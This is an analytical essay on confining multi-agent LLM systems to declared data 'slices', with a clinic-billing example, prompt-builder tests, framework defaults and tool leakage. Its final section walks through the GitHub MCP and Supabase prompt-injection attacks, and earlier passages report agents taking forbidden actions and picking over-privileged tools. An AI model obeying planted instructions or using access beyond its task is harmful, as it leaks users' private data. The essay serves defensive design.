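Replaying an agent's decisions does not require slices. If the software records every prompt and tool result, a reviewer can replay an agent with access to the whole database just as well, so replay is an argument for good logging. The slice rule makes it easier to show that an agent did not use particular data. Suppose a patient suspects that the clinic used therapy notes when it refused a claim. With an unrestricted agent, an investigator has to search the context of every relevant call. A declared footprint that excludes therapy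 notes rules out their use in all calls at once, as long as the prompt builder and tools obey it.

Recording everything also has a drawback, because the stored traces combine data that the slices kept apart. Sterling leaves the confidentiality of the audit log out of scope.

### Fresh and consistent data

Other agents and employees may change the shared data while an agent is working. Suppose an agent's tool reads a patient's abstinence tier at 10:00 and the claims at 10:05, and a positive test result arrives in between. The agent then has an old tier and a new list of claims, a combination that never existed in the database. A slice avoids this because the software computes the whole slice from a single state when it calls the agent.

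A slice can go out of date while the LLM is generating its response. In the formal model, nothing changes during a call because agents take turns. A real clinic would have to make everyone else wait or accept outdated slices. A tool that reads the database directly at 10:05 may well return fresher data than a slice taken at 10:00, so the rule is easier to justify by consistency than by freshness.

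The need for consistent state is only a weak reason to keep slices small, because the software could give every agent a consistent snapshot of the entire state. A narrow slice does have one advantage over a full snapshot, since changes to fields outside the slice can't make it stale.

### Write skew, and what actually prevents it

Fresh and consistent data would not have saved the $100,000 budget, since both agents could start from the same correct figures. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the amounts that agents A and B have spent, the invariant is

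$$x_A + x_B \leq 100{,}000.$$

Agent A's $45,000 and agent B's $60,000 each satisfy this constraint alone, but not together. Sterling takes the term "write skew" from Berenson and colleagues, who described the problem in databases in 1995. Write skew occurs when two changes are each acceptable from the same starting state but break a rule together.

The meta-agent prevents this by testing the proposals one at a time. Whichever proposal it tests second, A's or B's, fails because it would raise the total to $105,000. This keeps spending within the budget, but the order decides who gets the money, and the more useful purchase may be the one rejected.

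Theorem 1 extends this to all invariants. If the initial state satisfies them, so does every state the system can reach, for every possible oracle trace. The proof shows that each step preserves the invariants. Only an approval can change the domain state, and the meta-agent approves a proposal only after checking that the resulting state satisfies every invariant.

This proof never mentions what an agent has seen. Sterling distinguishes an "adjudicable" domain, which has fields, actions, invariants and a function for applying actions, from a full domain, which also has roles and footprints. Agent confinement needs a full domain, but Theorem 1 needs only an adjudicable one. (The paper is slightly inconsistent here, as it defines the running system only for full domains, but the proof uses nothing about roles.)

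If a badly written tool sends the billing agent every record in the clinic, observation confinement fails, but Theorem 1 still holds because the meta-agent tests each proposal the same way regardless of what the agent knew. Conversely, two perfectly confined agents can overspend the budget if no meta-agent checks their proposals. The slice rule protects confidentiality and limits damage, but the invariants depend on the meta-agent's check, so a builder who wants all these protections has to implement both.

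The slice rule and the invariants are more separate than one of Sterling's invariants for security disclosure suggests. That invariant requires that the slice for flaw A, reported to one company, contain no details of flaw B, reported to another. Formally, an invariant is a test of the domain state, so the meta-agent could use this one to reject a change that copied details of flaw B into the fields for flaw A. The meta-agent couldn't use it to detect a tool that showed flaw B to the wrong agent, because reading data leaves the state unchanged.

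### Does less context mean fewer mistakes?

The argument from relevance is based on the premise that a model's attention is limited, so unneeded text draws attention away from the facts that matter. A slice removes some of that text, so the agent should make fewer mistakes. *GenericAgent* (2026) accepts the premise but warns that a concise context may leave out something the task needs.

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested the premise by putting long passages of Shakespeare before mathematics and science problems. The mathematics set had 400 International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems, and the science set was GPQA-Diamond, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

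| Model | Mathematics, problem alone | Mathematics, after Shakespeare | Science, problem alone | Science, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 81.6 | 78.0 |

The irrelevant text seems to have made the models check their work less. They took almost as long to reach a first answer but stopped sooner afterwards. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from another model, Qwen3-32B, cut off the end and let the model continue. It stopped without further checking in 21% of cases when it saw only the problem, and in 46% when about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first.

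Less reasoning did not always reduce accuracy. The largest reduction in reasoning, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions as the second problem in a conversation, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Shakespeare is also a poor substitute for a clinic's database, because models could easily recognise it as irrelevant, whereas clinical notes might mislead a billing agent more or contain something useful.

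*Context Has a Price* (2026) tested three ways of shrinking a coding agent's context on 178 tasks from two software projects, Django and SymPy. Each method had to keep the share of solved tasks within five percentage points of the unmodified agent's. One method cut every command output longer than 2,000 characters down to its beginning and end. It failed to meet the requirement, and the agent ran about eight more commands per task. Another method, which trained the agent to request small pieces of files, was the only one that met the requirement. With it, the agent solved 1.7 percentage points more of the tasks, though the experiment did not establish that the method saved money.

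The truncation result is a warning for slice restriction, because in both cases software withholds data without asking the agent. A footprint should do better than a fixed character limit, since whoever declares it has considered what the work requires. But the successful method let the agent choose what to read. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off in other systems, where compressing the context saves money but may discard evidence the agent needs later.

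The more modest claim that withholding data need not do much harm has better support. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that users could remove a good deal of private detail from prompts without making the answers worse, and more with larger and more capable models. Slice restriction may also improve relevance, but for now that is a poor reason to adopt it.

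### When the slice leaves out the answer

The main objection is that an agent's slice may omit a fact that a correct decision depends on. In David's case, the billing agent's slice has the definitive tests of March 23 and March 26, but whether AHCCCS covers the second depends on his abstinence tier. The billing agent cannot determine coverage from the claim history, because a patient who had not relapsed could have the same history. The lab-order agent has good grounds for the second test, because the regulations require a definitive test to confirm a presumptive one. Only the clinical agent's data shows that David's tier has dropped.

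The billing agent should notice that it lacks the tier and stop, but results from *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) give some reason to doubt that it would. The benchmark tested six models on office tasks that required the agent to check whether it had permission to act. Agents took a forbidden action in 3.5% of cases when the records explicitly denied permission and in 10.3% when the evidence was missing. Most of the difference came from four of the 27 tasks, so it may not be a general tendency.

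If the billing agent proposes marking the test as covered, the meta-agent, which has the new tier, can reject the proposal and prevent a false promise to David. But a rejection leaves the domain state unchanged, so the billing agent's next slice is the same as before and doesn't show why the proposal was rejected. The agent might make the same proposal again. Theorem 1 guarantees only that nothing forbidden happens, and Sterling leaves for a later paper the question of whether something useful eventually happens.

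A mistake in the other direction could get through. Suppose David had not relapsed and the billing agent cautiously marked the second test as not covered. If the invariant only limits how many tests the clinic may mark as covered, this proposal passes, because it doesn't add to that number. David would then expect a bill for a test that AHCCCS pays for. To prevent this, the invariant has to require that a test be marked as covered if and only if the regulations cover it. But to check that, the meta-agent has to work out the answer itself, so the billing agent contributes very little.

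The builder could instead add the tier to the billing footprint, but that would reveal the relapse to another agent. As a compromise, trusted software could check whether AHCCCS covers the test and give the billing agent only a yes or no. That answer would still reveal a little, but less than the tier would.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks to measure how badly partial information can mislead a group of agents. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge. Across 15 models, groups that could discuss the problem chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

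Before any discussion, accuracy ranged from 8% to 22%, depending on the model. This is the closer comparison for Agentic Redux, because its agents can't exchange messages. The meta-agent wouldn't make up for that, because it only checks proposals. It could reject West City if it had an invariant about flooded bridges, but it would never suggest North Hill, the right answer.

These figures show how bad the results can get, but not how often that happens. Li and colleagues gave the agents shared facts that pointed to a wrong answer, and kept an automatically generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents scored at most 20% with partial information and at least 80% with all of it. Most of a clinic's claims are presumably less misleading, but David's case has the same structure and comes from real regulations.

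### Working out in advance what an agent needs

Regulations list the facts that matter in David's case, but no such list exists for open-ended work such as finding a bug with an unknown cause.

Restrictions can make coding agents less effective and more expensive to run. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full freedom and then under restrictions typical of a large company. Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible. Agents that failed because of the restrictions mostly ran out of time or submitted wrong solutions, and seldom stopped early.

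This experiment restricted network access, file writing and administrator privileges, so it doesn't measure the harm from withholding domain data. Its agents also learned of the restrictions only when a command failed, whereas a slice-restricted agent could receive in advance a list of the fields it lacks.

A footprint can be found by trial. *Aletheia* (2026) proposes running a coding task with all the requested permissions, then running it again from the same starting point with one removed. If the result still passes the same tests, the task didn't need that permission. The same method could work for fields, but if either of two fields is enough for the task, removing each one separately would make both look unnecessary. The method also covers only the tasks someone thought to try. If the test set were all routine claims with no relapse, for example, it would look as if billing never needs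 the tier.

Models can also predict what a task requires. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model on the user's device to examine the screen before a remote agent receives its contents. The model scores each element for sensitivity and for necessity to the current task. The software then removes unnecessary elements, replaces necessary but sensitive ones with placeholders and keeps the rest. If the user wants to answer an e-mail, for example, it hides a login code on the screen. The method greatly reduced the exposure of irrelevant sensitive data while keeping most of what the tasks required. But a mistaken score can remove something essential, and a reviewer can no longer tell in advance from the footprint what the agent will receive.

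People don't always know which permissions a task needs either. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) compared permission labels from a model with labels from humans on 60 office tasks. Reviewers examined 20 disagreements and attributed half to human error.

### Asking for a wider slice

If nobody can predict what an agent will need, the agent could start with a narrow slice and ask for more. The billing agent would request David's tier and give a reason, and a person or a policy would determine whether it got access. Builders could fit this into Sterling's definitions by declaring a second, wider billing role beforehand and calling it only after approval. Every role would still have a fixed footprint, but the software would have to clear the agent's conversation before the agent returned to the narrower role.

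This is probably the best reply to the main objection, but it depends on someone examining the requests. According to Tu and Tu, Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. A person who approves nearly everything provides little protection, and an attacker who controls an agent through prompt injection can make it send requests too. Anthropic then built a classifier that makes many of these decisions automatically. In Anthropic's own test on 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, and an outside test found a miss rate as high as 81%.

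Software could also learn what a particular user tends to allow. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicted users' choices with 94.4% accuracy on its high-confidence predictions, but only 66.9% without a record of the user's earlier decisions. Users in the study often granted more access than necessary, so a model that reproduced their choices perfectly would also grant too much access.

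Agents may also ask for more access than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models three narrow tools and three more powerful ones in 544 simulated scenarios where any of the six tools could do the job. Six of the models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios, while the three with the lowest rates, including GPT-5.2, did so in under 10%. Models chose the powerful tools more often after temporary errors, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. An agent whose proposals keep being rejected under a narrow slice might likewise ask for a wider one, whether or not that would help.

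It may be better to look up any unresolved details before giving the agent its task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which proposes authorising only the operations that a user's task implies, recommends this so that permission requests don't interrupt the task. For David, the software would look up the current testing limit and include it in the billing agent's task. Somebody would still have to know beforehand that the limit depends on the tier, and that the tier might have changed since the last claim.

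## Building a prompt from the slice alone

A prompt builder is ordinary code that assembles the text a model receives, such as software that looks up David's testing limit and writes it into the billing agent's task. Sterling leaves building prompts to developers, who need to know everything their builder reads.

Let $B(s)$ be the prompt that the builder produces for role $r$ when the whole domain state is $s$. The builder obeys the rule if there is some function $b$ such that, for every state $s$,

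$$B(s) = b(\text{project}_D(s,r),\, k),$$

where $k$ is material that does not depend on the domain state, such as the instructions and the current time. Anyone who had only the slice and $k$ could then produce the same prompt.

The surest way to satisfy this is to implement $b$ directly, as a prompt builder that takes only the slice and $k$ as arguments and runs in a process with no database credentials or shared files. Restricting the arguments is not enough, because in most programming languages a function can also use a global database connection.

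Few real builders are this simple, because they also draw on search indexes, stored memories and text from other agents. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, point out that any token in the context can contribute to the output. Even a stray line in a tool description can therefore affect what the agent does.

### What goes into a prompt

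Fixed instructions, such as "check claims against the insurer's rules", cause trouble only if their text depends on data outside the footprint. Developers often write them as templates with placeholders that the software fills in, and it's easy to add a placeholder for something outside the footprint, such as a patient's risk score. A script can catch this by comparing the placeholders with the footprint whenever someone edits the template. A person should review the edits too, because the script would miss an employee who reads the clinical notes and then types "be careful with David's claims" into the instructions.

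The user's question can also reveal domain state. An employee who asks whether the insurer will pay "now that David has relapsed" breaks Sterling's assumption that the oracle trace doesn't depend on that state. Software can screen questions for data with a standard format, which news of a relapse lacks. Microsoft, for example, lets organisations block Copilot prompts that contain credit card or passport numbers, although the check covers only typed text, not uploaded files.

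Worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like. If a developer copies them from real records, one patient's clinical notes may appear in the prompt of an agent that handles billing for all patients. Invented examples avoid this. Some developers automatically select past cases similar to the current one as examples. If the similarity score uses the whole patient record, the selection reveals something about the hidden fields, even when each example is harmless. The developer should therefore compute similarity from the slice alone.

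If the software filters retrieved documents after searching, documents outside the slice can affect how many passages the prompt contains. Suppose the builder finds the five passages closest to the question in an index of all the clinic's documents, then removes any clinical notes. If three of the five were notes, the billing agent receives two passages, but it would have received five if those notes had not been in the index. Filtering before ranking fixes this problem. A separate index for each role is safer still, because some keyword-search formulas weight a word by its rarity across the whole index, so hidden documents can change the order of the visible ones.

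Conversation history can carry old slices into a new call, as with the claim that was pending on Monday. Long-term memory can do the same over a longer period and across roles. If the clinical and billing agents save notes to one store, a search by either agent may return a note about David's relapse. Each role needs its own store, and ordinary code should choose which store to search, because a model could pick the wrong one.

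Summaries from other agents are harder to control, because the agent that wrote the summary received a different slice and the software can't easily determine which fields influenced each sentence. In Agentic Redux, shared fields can carry such summaries too. If the clinical and billing roles both had a free-text "notes" field, the clinical agent could propose the note "had a setback, see weekly", and the billing agent would later receive it in its own slice without breaking the rule. Builders can limit the problem by giving shared fields narrow types, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer.

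Tool descriptions can leak data from outside the slice when software generates them. For example, a description that lists an argument's permitted values might take them from the live database, and so include the names of patients in a drug programme. The selection of tools can also leak data. If the software offers a "file appeal" tool only for patients without a fraud flag, the tool's absence reveals the flag. Developers can prevent both problems by writing the descriptions in advance and giving each role the same tools every time.

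Error messages are probably the easiest part of a prompt to overlook. In Agentic Redux, the audit log's message for a failed invariant can use data from any field, such as "second definitive test in 7 days; tier reset on March 26". If a billing agent keeps repeating a rejected proposal, a developer might reasonably add that message to the next prompt, which would reveal the relapse. The agent should instead get a fixed sentence, such as "not approved, refer to a person", while the full message stays in the log. Database errors should also be replaced this way, since they can contain data from the row that caused them.

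### What frameworks pass on by default

Many developers use a framework instead of writing all this code themselves, and its defaults then determine what one agent receives from another.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets one agent hand a conversation to another. OpenAI says the new agent sees the entire previous conversation by default. A developer can change this with an input filter, a function that takes the existing input and returns a new one.

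Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has nearly the same default. According to UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, the receiving agent sees the global message history and adds its own history to it when it finishes, so data also flows back. Inspect leaves out system messages, but only because they can confuse other agents. An optional filter also removes tool calls. That could hide a patient record that a tool returned, but not the first agent's description of the record in its own words.

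LangGraph represents an agent system as a graph of steps that share one state. Each step receives the whole state unless the developer declares a narrower input schema. That schema is the closest equivalent to a footprint in these frameworks because it lists the fields a step receives, though code inside the step could still query a database directly. Google's Agent Development Kit also keeps a shared state for each session, and its prompt templates can insert values from that state by name.

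*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports similar defaults in older releases of other frameworks. In MetaGPT, every agent could see every role's messages, and in AutoGPT, any step could read any stored data. Frameworks usually pass on everything, or nearly everything, by default.

To enforce a footprint, it is easier to discard the conversation and write a new prompt from the slice than to filter the conversation. Filtering requires the developer to find every sentence that depends on a hidden field, and missing one can leak that field. OpenAI's input filter allows the developer to replace the conversation because the filter function can return entirely new input.

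OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes another arrangement, in which a main agent calls a specialist as a tool and stays responsible for the final answer. The specialist receives only the input that the main agent writes for it. This keeps the old conversation out of the specialist's prompt, but the prompt's contents now depend on a model's output.

### Leakage through messages and memory

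Models often include more information than necessary when they write prompts. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent gave the user a clean appointment confirmation but sent a second agent the patient's complete medical record. An audit of the final output would have missed this disclosure.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, and the task required three of them. Two experts in each area judged which fields were necessary. Five models worked through each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker. They counted a leak whenever a field outside the permitted set appeared, even in paraphrase. The table covers 4,979 pairs of runs.

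| Where the data appeared | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |

Splitting the work reduced leaks in the final output, but data leaked through the messages instead. Checking memory as well found no additional leaking runs, because every run that leaked through memory also leaked through a message or the output.

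In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, a message or the memory contained a leak but the final output did not. This is a share of all runs, although the paper calls it the share of violations that an output audit would miss. Such an audit would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked anywhere.

The absolute figures deserve some caution. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, and their results varied widely, with messages leaking in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. The paper also reports message leakage of only 28% to 35% in separate tests of four frameworks. It attributes the gap to the attacks included in the main experiment, but that can't be right, because messages leaked in 69.3% of that experiment's runs without any attack. The rate evidently depends heavily on the system's setup, so comparisons within one experiment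 are more informative.

In one such comparison, prompting the models to protect privacy reduced leaks in the final output from 48% to 19%, but leaks through messages and memory fell only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final output reduced leaks there to 1% but did not reduce leaks through messages and memory.

Enforcement in code worked much better. El Yagoubi and colleagues built an interceptor that masked any field outside the permitted set before it could enter a message or the memory, which is close to applying a footprint to both. In 120 scenarios on CrewAI and LangChain, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share data. The permitted set was presumably too narrow there, like a billing footprint that omits the tier.

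Such an interceptor has to catch hidden fields even when they are paraphrased. On 1,000 test passages, matching known markers and formats, such as Social Security numbers, found only 18% of the leaks. Adding an LLM judge raised this to 93%. Building the prompt from the slice alone removes the need for this detection, because the prompt builder never receives the hidden fields.

### The fixed-slice test

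Developers can check a prompt builder without reading all its code. If two states give the same slice, and $k$ is also the same, the builder has to produce the same prompt:

$$\text{project}_D(s_1,r) = \text{project}_D(s_2,r) \;\Rightarrow\; B(s_1) = B(s_2).$$

Conversely, if this condition holds for every pair of states, then $b$ exists, because one can define its value on a slice as the prompt for any state with that slice. The condition is therefore equivalent to the rule for prompts and gives a direct test of it.

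1. Choose a realistic state and a role.
2. Make a second state by changing fields outside the role's footprint. The result has to be a state that could occur, or a failure may mean nothing.
3. Fix everything in $k$, including the clock and any random choices.
4. Build the prompt from each state and compare the two texts character by character.

Sterling's Proposition 1 concerns the agent's actions, but prompts are easier to compare. Comparing them requires no calls to the model being tested, so a developer can run thousands of comparisons cheaply, and the model's randomness can't cause a difference between the texts. Comparing prompts is also stricter, since a model might happen to take the same action after two different prompts.

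Here are two states for the clinic. The billing footprint contains only the claim history.

| Field | In the footprint? | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim history | Yes | Definitive tests on March 23 and 26 | Definitive tests on March 23 and 26 |
| Tier | No | 90 or more | 0 to 30 |
| Rationale | No | Routine monitoring | Confirm a positive opioid screen |
| Clinical summary | No | "Doing well, no changes" | "Had a setback, see weekly" |

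Suppose the first version of the builder produces this prompt:

> Check these claims against the insurer's rules. Claims: definitive test, March 23; definitive test, March 26.

The text is identical in both states, so the builder passes. A developer then adds the clinical summary to give the agent some background. The builder now fails because the prompt ends with "Background: Doing well, no changes." in the first state and "Background: Had a setback, see weekly." in the second.

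A search of the second prompt for the hidden tier or the word "opioid" would have found nothing, because the summary contains neither. The comparison catches the leak because it doesn't depend on how the summary is worded.

The summary has its own row in the table because the clinical agent wrote it earlier and the software stored it. If the tester changed only the tier and the rationale, the stored summary would stay the same, both prompts would match and the builder would wrongly pass. Any stored data the builder can read, including memories, search indexes and cached prompts, has to be either in the footprint or among the things the tester changes. A cache can also hide a leak by returning the first prompt again when the tester asks for the second.

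A pass applies only to the states the tester tried. If the builder adds a warning when a patient has both a low tier and a fraud flag, changing one field at a time may never trigger it. Trying every state soon becomes impractical, since 20 hidden yes-or-no fields have more than a million possible combinations. Testing random combinations helps, and so does reading the builder's code for conditions that mention hidden fields.

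The test also can't detect a secret that is the same in both prompts. A worked example copied from a real patient's notes passes, even though it discloses those notes to every agent that receives it. A revealing comment in a shared free-text field also passes, because the field is part of the slice. The test covers only the initial prompt. Tools can add out-of-slice data later in the same call, so they need a separate test.

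### The Copilot fault

In January 2026, customers began reporting that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions from a user's work e-mail and files, was summarising confidential e-mails. Their organisations had set up a rule that was meant to stop Copilot from processing any item with a chosen sensitivity label, such as "Confidential".

In a February 3 advisory quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" for letting Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the sent messages presumably included whole threads, including some incoming mail. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10.

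Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes a statement in which Microsoft said its access controls had remained intact. This is plausible, because Copilot runs with the permissions of the person using it, and people may read their own sent mail. The fault was in how Copilot selected material for the model. Microsoft also said its data protection policies had remained intact, which is hard to reconcile with an advisory that they had failed to exclude labelled mail.

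A fixed-slice test could have caught this. The tester would put a labelled e-mail in each folder, change the e-mail's text and check whether the prompt changed. Office365ITPros says that Sent Items seems an easy folder to check, since confidential messages routinely end up there.

Even when the rule works, Copilot can reveal that a hidden item exists. The Office365ITPros article describes a test after the fix in which a user sent a confidential e-mail about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft's documentation confirms that excluded items can still appear in a response's citations. Copilot's answer therefore depends on whether the hidden e-mail exists, much like the "access denied" message in Goguen and Meseguer's example. The disclosure did no harm here, because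 the user had written the e-mail. But if the clinic's billing agent learned that a confidential note existed about David's test on March 26, it could infer that something had happened.

The rule also has documented gaps. It does not cover calendar invitations or e-mails sent before January 1, 2025. For stored files, it covers only those in SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business, Microsoft's two cloud storage services. When an administrator changes the rule, Copilot may take up to four hours to apply the new version.

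## Tools that read more than the slice

Even if a prompt builder passes the fixed-slice test, a tool can still give the agent hidden data. Sterling's proof of observation confinement assumes this can't happen. Tool results go into the oracle trace, and by definition nothing in the trace is a function of the domain state. Sterling also assumes that the surrounding software, including the harness that runs the tools, is available and works. The proof therefore applies only if the tools meet these assumptions, which has to be ensured separately.

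### Same slice, different traces

In the two clinic states from the fixed-slice test, the billing agent's slice contains only the claim history, which is the same in both. This time the agent calls a tool that fetches David's whole patient record.

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Slice | Definitive tests on March 23 and 26 | Definitive tests on March 23 and 26 |
| Tier in the tool's result | 90 or more | 0 to 30 |
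| Rationale in the tool's result | Routine monitoring | Confirm a positive opioid screen |

Let $\sigma$ be the slice, and let $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ be the two traces. The agent computes $\alpha_r(\sigma,\omega_1)$ in the first state and $\alpha_r(\sigma,\omega_2)$ in the second, and it may well act differently. This does not contradict Proposition 1, which implies that the agent would act the same way in both states if the tool returned the same record. This tool never returns the same record in both, so the proposition does not apply.

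Sterling's assumption is also stricter than necessary. The trace can depend on the domain state, as long as it does so only through the slice. Sterling puts model replies in the trace and explicitly allows tools that compute their results from the slice. If a prompt lists David's claims, which are part of the domain state, the model's reply depends on them. Taken literally, the definition of the trace would therefore exclude agents that Sterling means to allow.

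For a tool, let $T(s,q,e)$ be the result when the state is $s$, the agent's query is $q$, and $e$ is everything relevant from outside the domain state, such as the time or the text of a public regulation. The tool obeys the rule for role $r$ if there is some function $t$ such that, for all $s$, $q$ and $e$,

$$T(s,q,e) = t(\text{project}_D(s,r),\, q,\, e).$$

If every tool meets this condition and the prompt builder follows the rule, observation confinement holds for the running system. When two states have the same slice, and $e$ and the model's random choices are held fixed, the first prompts are identical, so the model makes the same first query. The tool returns the same result, so the next prompts are identical too, and this repeats until the agent returns its action. The argument can fail if even one tool breaks the condition.

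Developers can run the fixed-slice test on a tool by comparing its results instead of prompts, but they have to try many queries as well as many states. For example, the claims tool that sorts by a hidden severity score would pass with any patient with only one claim.

### How a tool exceeds the slice

A tool can break the rule in at least five ways, which often occur together.

| Fault | Example in the clinic | Repair |
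|---|---|---|
| The tool's credentials are broader than the role | The claims tool logs in with an account that can read clinical notes | Give each role its own account |
| The result has too many fields | A request for one claim returns the whole patient record | Return only named fields |
| The framework passes shared state to the tool | The tool receives the whole session state as a hidden argument and copies part of it into the result | Pass only the slice |
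| Agents share a cache or files | The billing agent opens a folder where the clinical agent saved a summary | Give each role its own storage |
| The arguments can select other records | The model supplies another patient's number | Have the software fill in the number |

A tool with credentials for the entire database still follows the rule as long as its results depend only on the slice. But the database will then allow any mistaken or malicious query, so only the tool's code enforces the rule.

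The easiest fault to miss when reviewing a footprint is a tool that reads other records, such as another patient's claims, because the claims field itself is permitted. The condition on $T$ catches this only if each patient has a separate state or separately named fields.

Tools can also return copies of domain data from elsewhere. If the insurer's website lists David's diagnoses, a tool that opens his page there can reveal them to the billing agent without accessing the clinic's database. Developers therefore have to check that $e$ is independent of the hidden fields.

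A tool's published description often doesn't show which fields the tool returns. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server offers a set of tools and describes each one. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools. All had a declared input format, but only 234 (about 13%) had a declared output format. For the rest, a reviewer has to read the code or run the tool to compare the returned fields with a footprint.

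### Rewriting the record tool

Here is a simple version of the tool that caused the trouble with David's record:

```python
def get_patient_record(patient_id):
    return db.fetch("SELECT * FROM patients WHERE id = ?", patient_id)
```

It returns every field, accepts any patient's number, and uses a global database connection with whatever permissions the clinic's software has. A replacement could take its data from the slice:

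```python
def definitive_tests_since(claim_history, start_date):
    return [(c.date, c.status) for c in claim_history
            if c.kind == "definitive" and c.date >= start_date]
```

The model now chooses only the start date. The software fills in `claim_history` from the slice it computed when it called the agent. If the function runs in a process with no database credentials or shared files, it cannot read the tier and returns the same two tests in both of David's states.

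The agent can no longer answer questions nobody foresaw. If an employee asks why the provider ordered the second test, the new tool can't return the rationale, as the old one would have. The agent also can't check whether the same lab sample was billed under two patients' names, because it has only one patient's claims. Each such task needs another tool or role, and every extra tool adds a description to the prompt.

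The new tool also adds no information about the domain. In Sterling's model the agent already has the whole claim history, so such a tool can only filter it or calculate from it. This is still useful because ordinary code counts dates reliably and the prompt builder can leave a long history out of the prompt.

A claim filed during the call won't appear until the next call. To avoid this, the tool could query the live database through a view, which is a stored query that exposes only chosen columns. The tool's account could read only that view, and the software would set the patient's number. The agent would then get current claims, but the clinic would lose the consistency that a slice provides.

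### Three cases from 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that the security company staged on its own test data. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. Anyone can post a bug report on a public repository, and they posted one that contained instructions for an agent.

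They then asked the agent, as the account's owner might, to look at the public repository's open bug reports. The agent read the malicious report, fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the Pacman game. The published text disclosed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code. The tools' credentials were too broad because the server works on the user's account and can access private data, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The arguments could also select other records, because the model could name any repository in the account. For this task, the footprint should have covered only the public repository. The agent would still have received the malicious report, because it was part of the permitted data, but it would have had no private data to publish.

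Invariant Labs recommends a rule, enforced by its own product, that limits an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the attack, but under the rule the agent can use whichever repository it opens first, whereas a footprint would specify the right one in advance. A GitHub access token that covered only the public repository would also have stopped the attack, without any inspection of calls, though Invariant Labs considers such permissions too rigid for many agents.

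The Supabase case involved similar faults. Supabase provides databases for app developers, and its MCP server lets an agent query them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes a scenario from General Analysis in which a developer asks the coding agent in Cursor to list the latest support tickets. In one ticket, an attacker has written instructions for the agent to read a private table of access tokens and copy its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them. The server's account could read that table, and the agent could write its own database queries, so its tool calls could name any table.

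General Analysis wrote that the account bypasses row-level security, the database's rules on which rows each user may see. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass those rules, which remain fully enforced, and that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The two positions are compatible because the database applied its rules correctly, but the rules exempted the account. Supabase acknowledged that the server had run at a higher privilege.

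Supabase offers three settings that narrow its tools, but none would have kept the tokens from the agent while still letting it read the tickets.

- *Read-only mode* runs queries as a database user that cannot make changes, and Supabase recommends it as the default. As Willison notes, it removes the attacker's way of getting the data out, which in this case was a database write. The agent would still have received the tokens.
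- *Project-scoped mode* limits queries to one project, but the tickets and the tokens were in the same database.
- *Feature groups* switch sets of tools on or off. Switching off the database tools would have hidden the tickets as well.

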